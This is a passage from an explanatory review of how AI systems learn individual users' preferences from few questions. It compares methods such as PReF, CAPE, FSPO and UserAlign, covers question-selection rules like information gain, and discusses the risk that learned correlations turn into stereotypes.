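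Kang describes diversity as necessary and sufficient for both results, but the necessity proof covers only online regret. The theorem for fixed datasets doesn't list diversity among its assumptions. It relies on technical conditions that the online theorem also uses, including the requirement that each user's best response beat the runner-up by a minimum margin. These conditions alone appear to guarantee the gap in predictions that Kang attributes to diversity in the online proof. If so, diversity may matter less within this model than Kang suggests, although the intuition about inseparable features still seems to apply outside it.

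Even when regret is bounded, mistakes can also take a very long time to stop. Kang simulated ten users and ten hidden features for 400,000 rounds, with one run at each of three settings. Most of the loss came early, but the last mistakes occurred after about 103,000, 225,000 and 380,000 rounds, or roughly 10,000 to 38,000 answers per user. The theorem covers only users already in the group, so it doesn't give the number of answers a newcomer would need once the system had learned the features.

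### One good option or the whole utility function?

A system that only has to recommend an option can stop asking questions much earlier than one that has to estimate the user's utility for every option. With 100 unrelated options and error-free answers, finding the best takes 99 comparisons and ranking them all takes at least 525. If the options are points on a two-feature map, the minimums fall to 7 and 24.

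A recommender can also tolerate errors in the estimated utilities. If the true values of two responses are 3 and 1, a system that estimates them as 2.5 and 1.5 still picks the right one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) explains that an estimation error changes a ranking only if it exceeds the margin between the options. The number of comparisons needed therefore depends on the margins, and also on how well the comparisons connect the options. If a user compares films only with films and books only with books, their answers cannot show whether they would rather watch a film or read a book, however many they give. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) showed in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* how the achievable accuracy depends on which pairs are compared.

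*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) gives a bound on the number of questions needed to pick one user's best response from a set of candidates. The bound grows with the number of features and falls with the square of either the margin between candidates or the loss the user will tolerate, whichever is larger. Once the tolerated loss exceeds the margin, doubling that loss reduces the bound about fourfold.

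*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) reports a smaller saving. Its method re-ranks the alternatives after each judgment and uses the new ranking to choose the next pair. The study allowed a loss of 5% and capped the additional comparisons at twice the number of alternatives. Stopping early saved 11% to 36% of those comparisons. In the runs that stopped early, the loss exceeded 5% at most 9.5% of the time, just under the intended limit of 10%.

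The disadvantage of stopping early is that the answers may be of little use for the next task. A search that finds the best of today's 20 restaurants may reveal almost nothing about which hotel the user would prefer tomorrow, whereas a good estimate of how the user weighs price against quiet would help with both choices. For an assistant that will handle thousands of tasks, asking a few extra questions about general preferences now could reduce the total number it needs to ask.

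For either goal, large savings come from structure that the system assumes before the first question, such as an order, a map, a short list of relevant features or features shared with other users. If the structure is wrong, more answers won't necessarily correct it. Jamieson and Nowak tested their error-tolerant method on human judgments of how similar 100 audio signals were, using a two-feature map of the signals. The method used only 14.5% of the possible comparisons, about 700 per ranking, but its rankings contradicted 31% of the human judgments. The map, which they had fitted to the complete data, contradicted 23%, so most of the disagreement would have remained even if the method had used every comparison.

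## How far can other people's answers replace this person's?

People's tastes often differ in similar ways. Some people want more detail than others, and some like a formal tone that others find stiff. A system can learn these common differences from many earlier users' answers, so a new user's answers only have to show where that user stands on each one. This knowledge is called a population prior.

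### Shared scores and personal weights

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, present a simple version of the idea called PReF. It uses a small number J of base reward functions, each of which scores responses on one quality. The scores are the same for everybody, and users differ only in the weight they give to each. A user's reward for response y to prompt x is

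r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_J φ_J(x, y)

where the φs are the base functions and the ws are that user's weights. Suppose there are two functions, for detail and formality, and a user has weights of 1.5 and −1. Response A is two points more detailed than response B and one point more formal. The difference in reward is 1.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 2, so by the Bradley-Terry formula the user picks A 88% of the time.

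PReF learns the functions from data, so nobody has to choose them in advance. The data form a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, and each cell records which response that user preferred. Training has two steps:

1. Singular value decomposition, a technique that approximates a large table by combining a few patterns, supplies rough starting values for the functions and the weights.
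2. A neural network then adjusts both so that the Bradley-Terry probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, with a penalty on large weights.

The first step and the penalty are there because the model multiplies functions by weights. Doubling every score and halving every weight leaves every prediction unchanged, so many solutions fit equally well, and training from a random start gave erratic results.

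For a new user, the base functions stay fixed and only the weights are unknown. An ordinary logistic regression estimates them by predicting the user's choice between two responses from the differences in the responses' scores. It has a single best solution, which a computer finds quickly. With 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues saw little benefit from more than six base functions. Estimating six weights takes far fewer answers than training a whole reward model.

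To test PReF, the researchers had a language model play 84 users, each with two traits such as a liking for short answers. They compared it with two earlier methods, VPL and PAL, after different numbers of answers from a new user:

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

These percentages are described as win rates over the untuned model's responses in the table's caption, but as AUC-ROC, a measure of how well the scores separate preferred responses from rejected ones, in the paper's text. Either way, VPL did as well as PReF after five answers and stopped improving after ten.

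A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as many answers to match PReF. That is a weak baseline, because it has to learn even what nearly everyone likes from one person's choices. A single model trained on everyone's pooled answers is a stronger baseline, since it needs no answers from the new user. PReF overtook it after five answers from each simulated user.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tried instructions that PRISM participants had written for themselves, using language models to judge the responses on the participants' behalf. Responses that followed these instructions beat unpersonalized ones 61.9% of the time. PReF's responses beat unpersonalized ones 76.7% of the time after five answers and 80.2% after ten.

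### Other things that users can share

VPL, from *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), uses the same encoder and reward model for all users. The encoder is a network that compresses a user's answers into a list of numbers called a latent code, and the reward model uses that code to score responses. Computing a new user's code takes one pass through the encoder and no fitting, but extra answers may not change the code much, which would explain why VPL stopped improving in the PReF test.

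*PAL* (2024) gives each user an ideal point, as in the map of items described earlier, and assumes it is a blend of a few shared prototypes. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes these prototypes as fundamental preference profiles. The proportions can't be negative and must add up to one, so every user's ideal point lies between the prototypes.

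*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weighted sum as PReF but restricts the weights as PAL does. The name is short for low-rank reward modeling, where "low-rank" means that a few base functions account for everyone's tastes.

Two other methods use meta-learning, which trains a system to adapt quickly. Meta Reward Modeling, from *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), shares the starting weights across users as well as the base functions. It divides each training user's answers into two parts. It adjusts the shared starting weights slightly to fit the first part, tests the resulting predictions on the second, and then changes the starting weights so that the same small adjustment would have predicted the second part better. Training also emphasizes users whose choices the method predicts badly.

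*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) trains the language model itself to infer a user's taste from a handful of examples. The model is given a few of a user's choices in the prompt and trained to produce what that user would prefer next, across many users. Eight choices between two options can distinguish at most 2⁸ = 256 kinds of user. The training data contain more than a million preferences, all generated by language models.

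On 1,500 simulated users, FSPO's responses beat the untuned model's 82.6% of the time, compared with 67.3% for VPL. When the FSPO model wrote a description of the user before answering, it won 90.3% of the time, almost the same as when it was given the true description (90.9%). A model trained with the same objective, but apparently without any examples from the user, won 72.4% of the time, so ordinary pooled training did better than VPL here.

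These simulated users were easier to learn from than real people. Singh and colleagues rewrote the users' descriptions until their preferences became consistent, which cut the average entropy of an answer from 0.92 bits to 0.19. An entropy of 0.19 bits corresponds to a user who errs 3% of the time, whereas the repeated comparisons discussed earlier suggest that people err about 20% of the time. They also regenerated data when the simulated users disagreed with one another too much, so the population had shared structure by design.

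Another method, *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), trains on responses that nobody has judged as well as on users' comparisons. Comparisons determine only the difference between two responses' scores, so a single score is meaningless on its own. For example, a pair scored 101 and 100 expresses the same preference as a pair scored 1 and 0, yet the rejected response in the first pair outscores the preferred one in the second. PerSPL makes scores comparable across prompts by pushing each pair's average score towards zero. It then uses each user's own comparisons to estimate how likely they are to favour a response with a given score, and adds its confident predictions to the training data.

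Xu and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets. The table gives the percentage of new users' choices that each method predicted correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

| Method | PersonalLLM (simulated users) | HelpSteer2 (simulated users) | Reddit summaries (real users) | Chatbot Arena (real users) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers per new user | 9 | 10 | 50 | 12 |
| One pooled model | 89.0 | 63.2 | 65.2 | 78.1 |
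| VPL | 89.8 | 59.6 | 57.0 | 61.9 |
| PAL | 85.2 | 56.9 | 57.5 | 58.4 |
| LoRe | 94.0 | 70.1 | 67.7 | 78.4 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 92.0 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 77.2 |
| PerSPL | 95.5 | 71.2 | 70.3 | 81.0 |

VPL and PAL probably scored low mostly because of the language models they used rather than their designs. Both ran on the small, old models that came with their published code, while the other methods used text features from a reward model with 8 billion parameters. When Cai and colleagues gave nearly all the methods the same features, VPL reached 67.9% on the Reddit summaries, PAL 66.7% and LoRe 68.8%.

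The unjudged responses also account for little of PerSPL's lead. On HelpSteer2 and the Reddit summaries, removing them lowered accuracy for new users by 0 to 0.6 points. They helped more in an experiment on PersonalLLM in which Xu and colleagues deliberately reversed 20% of the answers. The gain was 3.2 points there, but only 0.7 when the unjudged responses came from language models that had produced none of the judged ones.

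### Predicting preferences without asking about them

The methods so far learn from choices between responses. CAPE, the system Bose and colleagues built for the back-pain example, asks users about their preferences directly, such as how much they want a conversational tone. It also predicts the preferences it has no time to ask about.

CAPE does the most demanding learning offline, before the new user arrives. It learns from complete profiles of earlier users how their preferences correlate. Suppose there are two types of user. Among type 1 users, 90% want detailed explanations and 80% want worked examples. Among type 2 users, the figures are 20% and 30%. If 40% of users are type 1, then half of all users want worked examples (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3).

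A new user now says they want detail. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they belong to type 1 rises from 40% to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 75%. The probability that they want worked examples also rises, from 50% to 67.5%, although the system has not asked about worked examples. The system can then ask about a different preference next. CAPE can work with types like these, but the version in the main experiments uses linear regression. It predicts each preference from the answers so far and tracks how uncertain each prediction is.

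The experiments covered medicine, mathematics, social reasoning and common sense. Each method used a simulated user's answers to five questions to predict the user's full profile, and GPT-4.1 wrote a response based on that prediction. A GPT-4.1 judge then scored how well the response suited the user. In the table, 0% is the score for a response written with no information about the user's preferences, and 100% is the score for one written from the user's true profile.

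| Method | Questions | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted 8-billion-parameter model | 5 | 22.3% | 29.1% | 31.4% | 18.2% |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 5 | 71.4% | 76.2% | 71.3% | 55.2% |
| Population average | 0 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 82.1% | 72.4% |
| CAPE | 5 | 77.4% | 80.1% | 87.3% | 78.2% |

In these experiments, using only other people's answers worked far better than asking the user five questions without them. The population average, which asks no questions and assumes that every user has the average preferences of earlier users, reaches 72% to 82% of the ideal. CAPE's five questions add 4.2 to 5.8 points, or about one per question, and close 16% to 29% of the remaining gap. The prompted model, which asks five questions but has no data about other users, reaches only 18% to 31% of the ideal.

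In Kirk and colleagues' PRISM-X results, most of the improvement for real people also came from tastes that participants shared. But five more points on average could matter a great deal to a few users, such as the physical therapist in the back-pain example.

The learned correlations are essential to what the questions add. When Bose and colleagues removed them, so that each answer affected only the preference it was about, performance stayed close to the population average however many questions the system asked. Most answers had little direct use, since each user cared about only a few of the 15 preferences. (Choosing the questions adaptively saved about one question compared with choosing at random.)

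### Why 12,000 parameters beat 8 billion

CAPE's regression has about 12,000 parameters, with 29 weights for each of roughly 400 preferences across the four domains. It beat an 8-billion-parameter language model that Bose and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. Both were trained on the same complete profiles, though in different forms.

The regression is trained on every preference in every profile, and each one corrects a particular prediction. The language model gets the user's five replies and a single score for its final response, which doesn't show which questions were useful. There are 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11 = 360,360 possible sequences of five questions from a set of 15, and the model has to find good ones by trial and error while also learning which preferences go together.

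In practice, the model settled on the same mathematics questions for every user, regardless of their replies. In one medical task, it asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, none of which concerned anything any of them cared about. Its general knowledge helped little because choosing from a fixed list of questions depends more on statistics about users than on skill with language.

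Bose and colleagues conclude that model size matters little for this task. But their comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of size and training, because it didn't include a large model trained on the individual preferences in each profile. It provides stronger evidence that detailed feedback works better than a single final score.

A large part of CAPE's reported savings in questions comes from starting with a good population average. To match CAPE, the reinforcement-learning model needed 2.5 times as many questions in mathematics, 7 times as many in medicine and more than 15 times as many in the other two domains. But in three of the four domains, that model scored lower after five questions than the population average did after none.

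CAPE also needs earlier users to have supplied complete profiles, which covered 20 to 30 preferences per task in these tests. Simulated users can do this without effort, but the first real users would have to answer many questions so that later ones could answer only five.

### New users who differ from earlier ones

A population prior helps most people but makes unusual preferences slower to learn. Suppose 95% of earlier users wanted short answers. New users who share that preference need not reply to any questions, but a user who wants long answers has to reply to three before that becomes the more likely preference. The probability that this user wants long answers starts at 5% and rises to 17% after one reply that is 80% reliable, 46% after two and 77% after three, even if every reply reflects their true wish. In the earlier example, which began at even odds, one such reply was enough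 to reach 80%.

Those extra answers eventually correct the system if it can represent what the user wants, but it may not be able to. If no earlier user cared whether a response was easy to follow when read aloud, none of the base functions will score that quality, and no choice of weights can make up for it. PAL and LoRe are more restrictive still because they don't allow negative weights, so they can't reverse a base function for a user who dislikes what it rewards. A separate model for each user learns slowly, but other people's tastes don't limit what it can learn.

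A method can be much less accurate for new users than for those it trained on, even when both come from the same population. Lee and colleagues tested several methods on simulated users with very diverse tastes. PReF predicted 94.4% of choices correctly for users it had trained on but only 81.1% for new users, while a pooled model scored 90.5% on the new users. VPL, PAL and LoRe also scored slightly below the pooled model. When the users' tastes were more alike, PReF's accuracy for new users rose to 90.4%, but the pooled model's rose to 94.6%.

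One possible reason is PReF's penalty on large weights, which pulls a new user's weights towards zero. Weights of zero describe someone who is indifferent to everything, so PReF has to learn even the tastes that nearly everyone shares from the user's few answers. Meta Reward Modeling avoids this by starting from weights that suited earlier users. Lee and colleagues' own method represents each user as a probability distribution that stays wide when answers are few or contradictory, and it keeps that distribution close to patterns learned from the population. This method scored 95.1% on the same new users and was the only personalized method to beat the pooled model.

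Among real users in PRISM, Cai and colleagues' method was about 38% accurate for the tenth whose choices it predicted worst, which is worse than guessing. Chance alone could produce a figure this low. If a model were right 65% of the time for everybody and each user supplied ten test comparisons, the tenth with the lowest scores would average about 37%. PRISM has too few test answers per person to show whether the method fails people with unusual preferences or these users scored low by chance.

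### When few people have judged the same responses

PReF needs several people to judge each pair of responses. Suppose Ana prefers the longer of two poems and Ben prefers the shorter of two answers about tax. They may have different tastes, or they may both like long poems and short tax advice. The system could distinguish these two possibilities if Ana and Ben had both judged both pairs.

Real datasets rarely have this overlap. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so almost no two of them judged the same responses. Shenfeld and colleagues had to add about 50 language-model judgments per prompt before they could use the dataset. In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) reviewed five datasets of personal preferences and found only one, PersonalLLM, where individual users judge the same responses. Those users are simulated by mathematically combining existing reward models.

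LoRe and most of the other methods can train without overlap. They use a language model's text features to detect similarities between, for example, a long poem and a long answer about tax. Results conflict on whether this works well enough. Bose, Xiong and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71.0% of new PRISM users' choices from about four examples each, ten points more than a pooled model. But Cai and colleagues, using the same dataset and number of random splits, found 63.1% for LoRe and 64.2% for the pooled model. Lee and colleagues, using a much smaller language model, found 59.7% and 60.2%, respectively.

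The best personalized methods in those two later papers beat the pooled model on PRISM by only about one point. Inconsistent answers can't fully explain why the gain is so small. If people answer with 80% reliability, a model that knew each user's preferences perfectly would still match about 80% of their recorded choices. So better predictions seem possible, but not from a handful of answers about unrelated topics.

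More answers per person help a little. On the Reddit data, which include 50 answers from each new user, Cai and colleagues' method beat the pooled model by 1.3 points when both used the same text features. Xu and colleagues found a 4.4-point lead for the same method, but their pooled model scored three points lower than Cai and colleagues' pooled model on much the same task. So how carefully researchers train the pooled model can matter as much as which personalized method they choose.

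FaST avoids the problem by using no other users' answers. A language model reads a fixed questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions and proposes about 20 features, such as humour, that distinguish the possible responses. A second, smaller model scores each response on each feature, and the system learns only the new user's 20 weights. The user's answers can stay on their own device, and an unusual combination of tastes is no harder to learn than a common one. But the user has to answer more questions. In Thonet and colleagues' tests, the system learned each simulated user's weights using 50 to 64 answers, ten times as many as CAPE needs.

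### When a correlation becomes a stereotype

In the example with two types, hearing that a user wants detail raised the probability that they also want worked examples to 67.5%. A system that therefore gives worked examples to everyone who wants detail will be wrong about 32.5% of them, even though they answered its question truthfully. If the two types correspond to age groups or nationalities, the system will stereotype people by group without asking which group they belong to.

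Synthetic training data can contain stereotypes. Singh and colleagues built the simulated users for FSPO's general question-answering test from age, place and gender, and had a language model write some questions to fit each trait. In one example, a user asks how to learn to cook. They suggest that a video might suit someone younger and more comfortable with technology, while a recipe book or a class might suit older people. A system that learns from such data could recommend classes to anyone whose other answers resemble those of an older person. The researchers warn that personalization can reinforce users' biases. They kept to harmless topics such as travel and left reducing bias to future work.

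Bose and colleagues likewise warn that correlations learned from a population may carry social biases, and that a system may rely too heavily on preferences it has only inferred. They recommend telling users when a response is based on an inference and letting them correct it. Correction works well for something visible, like an unwanted joke, but a patient who receives a simplified answer about back pain may never find out that a more precise one was available. When a preference determines what information a person gets, it is better to ask about it directly than to infer it.

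## Which question should be asked next, and in what form?

A system that can ask only five or ten questions has to choose them from a very large number of possibilities. Suppose an assistant wants to know whether a new user likes short or long answers, and a casual or formal tone. Based on data from earlier users, there is a 60% chance that the new user likes short answers and, independently, an 80% chance that they like a casual tone. The assistant has three pairs of responses it could show. The first differs only in length, the second only in tone, and the third only in the position of a comma. The user's reply reflects their true preference 80% of the time for length and tone, but for the comma they are equally likely to pick either response.

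### Choosing between the three pairs

Random choice picks each pair a third of the time. Uncertainty sampling picks the pair whose reply is hardest to predict. For the pair that differs in length, the user will choose the short version with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%, which is 0.99 bits of uncertainty. Maximum information gain starts from the same figure but subtracts the uncertainty about the reply that would remain if the assistant already knew what the user wanted.

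| Pair | Uncertainty about the reply | Uncertainty if the user's wishes were known | Information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.99 bits | 0.72 bits | 0.27 bits |
| Tone | 0.90 bits | 0.72 bits | 0.18 bits |
| Comma | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 0 bits |

Choosing a question at random gains 0.15 bits on average, while uncertainty sampling picks the comma question and gains nothing. Because the reply leaves the assistant's beliefs unchanged, uncertainty sampling keeps picking the same question.

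To maximize information gain, the assistant asks about length. If the user chooses the short version, as expected, another question about length is worth only 0.14 bits, so the assistant asks about tone next. If the user chooses the long version, a second question about length is worth 0.22 bits, so the assistant asks it before asking about tone.

The two rules disagree here only because the comma question is noisier than the others. When all questions are equally noisy, the third column of the table is constant and the rules agree. In their experiments with CAPE, Bose and colleagues used whichever rule worked better on validation data for each domain.

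Whether an answer counts as noise also depends on what the system is trying to learn. CAPE's version of information gain measures how much a reply reveals about the hidden pattern that connects a user's preferences. If a taste for puns is unrelated to the user's other preferences, a question about puns scores zero, even though the answer would matter to someone who loves them.

Robotics researchers ran into the comma problem with a rule called volume removal, which favours the questions expected to eliminate the most probability. A reply about the comma multiplies the probability of every hypothesis by 0.5, so the total falls from 1 to 0.5. Volume removal counts this as eliminating half the possibilities, even though rescaling returns every hypothesis to its original probability. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a question with identical options always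 gets the highest possible score. The rule had worked in practice only because the search usually got stuck on some other question before reaching one with identical options.

Information gain avoids this, but it still accounts for only the next question. The 2019 paper offered a proof that always asking the most informative next question comes close to the best possible sequence. In *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) acknowledged that there is no such guarantee, because a question can become more valuable after certain answers. In the example, the question about tone is worth 0.18 bits at first, but 0.28 bits after a reply that favours the formal version.

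### Planning a set of questions together

Optimal experimental design chooses a whole set of questions at once. Suppose the user's utility is a weighted sum of features, and let x be the list of differences between the two options in a question. That question contributes

p(1 − p) x xᵀ

to an information matrix, where p is the chance that the user picks the first option. The inverse of the total matrix approximates the variance of the estimated weights. An A-design minimises the sum of those variances, a D-design maximises the determinant of the matrix, and a V-design minimises the error in whichever predictions the system will need. The comma pair has x = 0 and so contributes nothing.

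Suppose the assistant can ask 20 questions to estimate how much a user cares about length and tone. It could ask ten about each. If every p is one half, the estimate of each weight then has a variance of 0.4. It could instead ask ten questions where one response is both longer and more formal, and ten where one is longer but less formal. Every reply then gives information about both weights, and each variance falls to 0.2.

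But p depends on the weights, which nobody knows in advance. Schacht and colleagues set p to one half for pairs, as here. If both true weights are 1.4, the user answers half of the combined questions very predictably, and the total variance is only about 10% lower than with separate questions. Combined questions also make the user weigh two things at once, which is probably harder.

Schacht and colleagues tested their plan on GPT-4.1-mini, which chose among four images at a time according to a given style. A model trained on its answers to the planned questions predicted about 60% of its new choices, whether it had 60 training choices or 300. Guessing would predict 25%. With random questions, accuracy fell as the number of training choices shrank.

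### Looking for one good option

All of these rules are meant for learning the user's preferences in general. A system that needs to find only one good option can leave many of those preferences unlearned. Preferential Bayesian optimization, which Javier González and colleagues introduced in 2017, searches for such an option using a statistical model that gives every option an estimated utility and a margin of error, and assumes that similar options have similar utilities. After each comparison, the method updates the model and picks the next pair to help find a better option.

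Suppose option A has a known utility of 5. Option B is worth 0 or 4 and option C is worth 4 or 6, each with equal probability. One rule for this kind of search picks the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility. That value is 5.5 for A and C and 5 for the other two pairs, so the system compares A with C. A rule that maximizes information gain would compare B with C, even though B can never be the best option, because the reply is informative about both and provides 0.21 bits, against 0.16 for A and C.

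UserAlign, the method in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (published in November 2025), searches a fixed pool of 20 text responses or 40 images. An existing model converts each one into a list of numbers, and the unknown is how much weight the user gives to each number. UserAlign works as follows:

1. It picks the response that looks best on the answers so far.
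2. It picks as challenger the response that could beat the first by the widest margin, under any weights it has not yet ruled out.
3. It asks the user to choose between them and discards all weights that disagree with the reply.
4. It stops when no challenger could win by more than a set tolerance.

The third step treats every reply as correct, which greatly reduces the number of questions needed. On food recommendations for users simulated by GPT-4o-mini, UserAlign asked about 19 questions, and its final choice beat the model's default response 99% of the time. A version that allowed for errors reached the cap of 199 questions without finishing, and its choice won 85% of the time. A mathematically safe margin for error is so wide that a few dozen answers hardly narrow it.

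A plain knockout, in which the winner of each comparison is compared with the next response, needs 19 questions for 20 responses and 39 for 40 images. At its strictest setting, UserAlign needed at least as many, asking 19 to 21 questions in the text tests and about 49 for the pool of 40 images. Its model of the responses saves questions only with a looser tolerance. At one such setting, it asked between 11 and 12 questions, and its choices won 100% of the time on food and 95% on travel.

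The paper justifies the assumption by arguing that people usually have clear, stable preferences during a short session about one task. The evidence on repeated answers makes this doubtful when the responses are similar. If each reply is correct 80% of the time, the person's favourite wins five comparisons in a row only about a third of the time. UserAlign is also unlikely to detect a wrong reply. It describes each of the 20 responses with 64 numbers, so some set of weights fits almost any ranking, and a wrong reply rarely contradicts the others. If the replies do contradict each other, UserAlign uses the weights that fit them best and stops asking questions.

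However, mistakes are most common between close options, so a response chosen by mistake is often nearly as good as the better one. This may be why UserAlign still did well with people. The researchers recruited 960 participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Half played a given character, and the rest followed their own tastes. For those who followed their own tastes, the table gives the percentage of final choices that beat the default response.

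| Task | Answers | UserAlign | Random pairs | No questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food | 5 | 79% | 73% | 44% |
| Food | 10 | 86% | 77% | 44% |
| Images | 10 | 80% | 78% | 42% |
| Images | 20 | 82% | 79% | 42% |

Each percentage for the two questioning methods comes from 120 sessions, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. Asking any questions at all made far more difference than choosing the pairs well.

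### How much does choosing the question add?

Estimates of the benefit of choosing questions, rather than asking random ones, vary widely. Shenfeld and colleagues found that PReF did as well with 15 chosen comparisons as with more than 40 random ones. In CAPE, five adaptive questions worked as well as six random ones. After five questions, adaptive choice had closed 24% of the gap between the population average and a perfect profile, compared with 21% for random choice. Simulated users supplied the answers in CAPE, and language models supplied at least part of the preference data for PReF.

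The most likely reason for the difference is the quality of the random questions. Two random responses to the same prompt may hardly differ in anything the user cares about, so many random comparisons, like the comma pair, reveal little. PReF avoids these by finding the combination of weights it is least sure of, then having a language model generate two responses that differ widely along that combination. CAPE picks from a fixed list of 15 preferences, each of which some users care about, and never asks about the same one twice, so even a random question from its list is reasonable.

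CAPE's learned correlations also make random questions more useful, so choosing questions carefully adds less. Careful selection can help PReF more because PReF has to learn even common tastes from the answers.

The UserAlign results are consistent with this explanation. In the food task, where half the pool consisted of ordinary responses to the same question and many were nearly identical, five chosen pairs did about as well as ten random ones. But choosing pairs brought little benefit in the image task, where the pool was a similar mixture, and no study has varied the quality of the random questions while keeping everything else fixed. The measures also differ, since Shenfeld and colleagues measured how well the system predicted choices, while Bose and colleagues scored the final response.

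### Pairs, rankings and ratings

The form of a question limits how much any answer can carry, and also determines how much work the user has to do.

| Form | Most an answer can carry | What the user does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pair | 1 bit | Reads two options and picks one |
| Pair with an "about equal" button | 1.6 bits | The same |
| Five-point rating | 2.3 bits | Reads one option and scores it |
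| Ranking of three | 2.6 bits | Reads three options and orders them |
| Pair plus a comparison on each of six features | 7 bits | Reads two options and gives seven replies |
| Demonstration | No fixed limit | Performs the task |
| Open question | No fixed limit | Writes an answer |

Noise reduces all of these maximums. Per option read, a pair gives at most 0.5 bits and a ranking of three at most 0.86, so rankings are attractive when reading takes most of the time. A rating seems to require even less reading, and unlike a comparison, it can show that the user dislikes all the options. But people use rating scales inconsistently. In PRISM, near-identical exchanges received very different scores.

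Adding an "about equal" button has almost no downside. In the model Bıyık and colleagues used, a user presses it 46% of the time when the options are equally good. When the utilities differ by 2, the user presses it 22% of the time and picks the worse option 5% of the time, down from 12% without the button. In that case, if the assistant started at even odds about which option was better, the button raises the expected information gain from 0.47 to 0.52 bits. In simulations, the button consistently reduced the number of wrong answers.

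### Asking for reasons

A choice between two options doesn't reveal the reason for it. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also asked people for the reason, using imaginary mushrooms with six features such as colour, shape and smell. One group only chose the better of two mushrooms. A second group also compared them feature by feature, and a third did both and described in words which features mattered.

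The method assumes that any feature a person doesn't mention is irrelevant to that choice. If someone mentions only colour and shape, swapping the two mushrooms' weights should not change the answer. Four unmentioned features can be swapped in up to 15 combinations, and each combination becomes an extra training example. These examples aren't independent evidence, though, and if the person forgot to mention smell, every example that swaps it may be wrong.

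The combination produced more accurate reward estimates from fewer mushroom pairs than simple choices did, especially when only one or three features mattered. It therefore suits users who care about a few things. However, the 36 participants knew exactly which features mattered because the researchers had given them scoring rules to apply, and someone explaining their own taste in prose may not know this.

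The results on effort are puzzling. People who compared every feature took longer and found the task harder than people who only chose between mushrooms. People who compared every feature and also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase in time or difficulty. Peng and colleagues suggest that describing what matters feels natural, but each group had only 12 people, too few to rule out an increase.

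### Demonstrations before questions

A user can also demonstrate what they want. Bıyık and colleagues had people steer a robot arm through a task, used the demonstrations to form a rough estimate of each person's preferences, and then refined that estimate with comparisons. They proved that, in their model, starting with demonstrations yields at least as much information as starting with comparisons. This is because a demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes, but the system can choose better questions after seeing one. In simulations, the order made only a small difference.

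Having a demonstration at all made a larger difference. One simulated demonstration followed by 10 comparisons worked as well as 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. The simulated demonstrations were close to ideal, though. On the robot-arm task, where good demonstrations are hard to give, three demonstrations worked less well than one.

Fifteen people then tried two systems. One learned from five demonstrations, and the other learned from a single demonstration and 15 comparisons. They preferred the second and thought its robot did the job better, but they did not find it significantly easier to use. Many struggled to control the arm. Some also complained about the wait for comparisons, which took about 45 seconds each to generate.

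### Open questions

Users who answer in their own words can state several preferences in one sentence, including some the designers didn't anticipate. In generative active task elicitation, which Belinda Li and colleagues proposed in 2023, a language model interviews the user. It may ask an open question, such as what the user looks for in a news article, or invent a borderline case and ask the user to judge it. Li and colleagues reported that the answers were often more informative than instructions users wrote unprompted.

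Writing good questions has proved hard. Bose and colleagues cite a large 2026 evaluation of leading models. When these models tried to ask about preferences, the resulting response fit the user worse than a generic one 29% of the time. Bose and colleagues also tested CollabLLM, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to hold helpful conversations. It changed its next question in response to the user's reply 28% to 44% of the time, but its questions kept returning to generic topics such as the user's background. Its responses reached only 20% to 26% of the ideal, far less than CAPE's did.

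CollabLLM had no data about other users' preferences, so the comparison doesn't show that open questions are inferior. But information gain is harder to calculate for open questions than for fixed options, because the system needs a probability for every possible reply and nobody can list the possible replies to an open question. A statistical model could choose the topic and a language model could phrase the question. Bose and colleagues leave free-form questions to future work.

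### Informative questions that people dislike

If a robot car's only information is that a passenger wants to merge at between 20 and 30 miles per hour, asking them to compare 24.9 with 25.1 would halve the range if they never erred, but a real passenger can't tell those speeds apart. Choosing questions by information gain avoids this problem without any special adjustment, because a nearly random answer provides little information. The method favors comparisons between speeds far enough apart for the passenger to have a clear preference.

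Bıyık and colleagues tested whether people notice the difference between questions chosen by information gain and questions chosen by volume removal. Fifteen participants answered questions about simulated driving and throwing, and 12 about a real robot arm. Each task had 15 questions of each kind, in random order. Participants rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also more often preferred the behaviour the system had learned from those questions.

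A question that is easy in this sense has a predictable answer once the preference is known. It may still take a long time to read, for example if it asks for a choice between two long essays with opposite styles. Bıyık and colleagues therefore allow a separate penalty for each question, and in one experiment they used it to favour pairs that differ mainly in a single feature.

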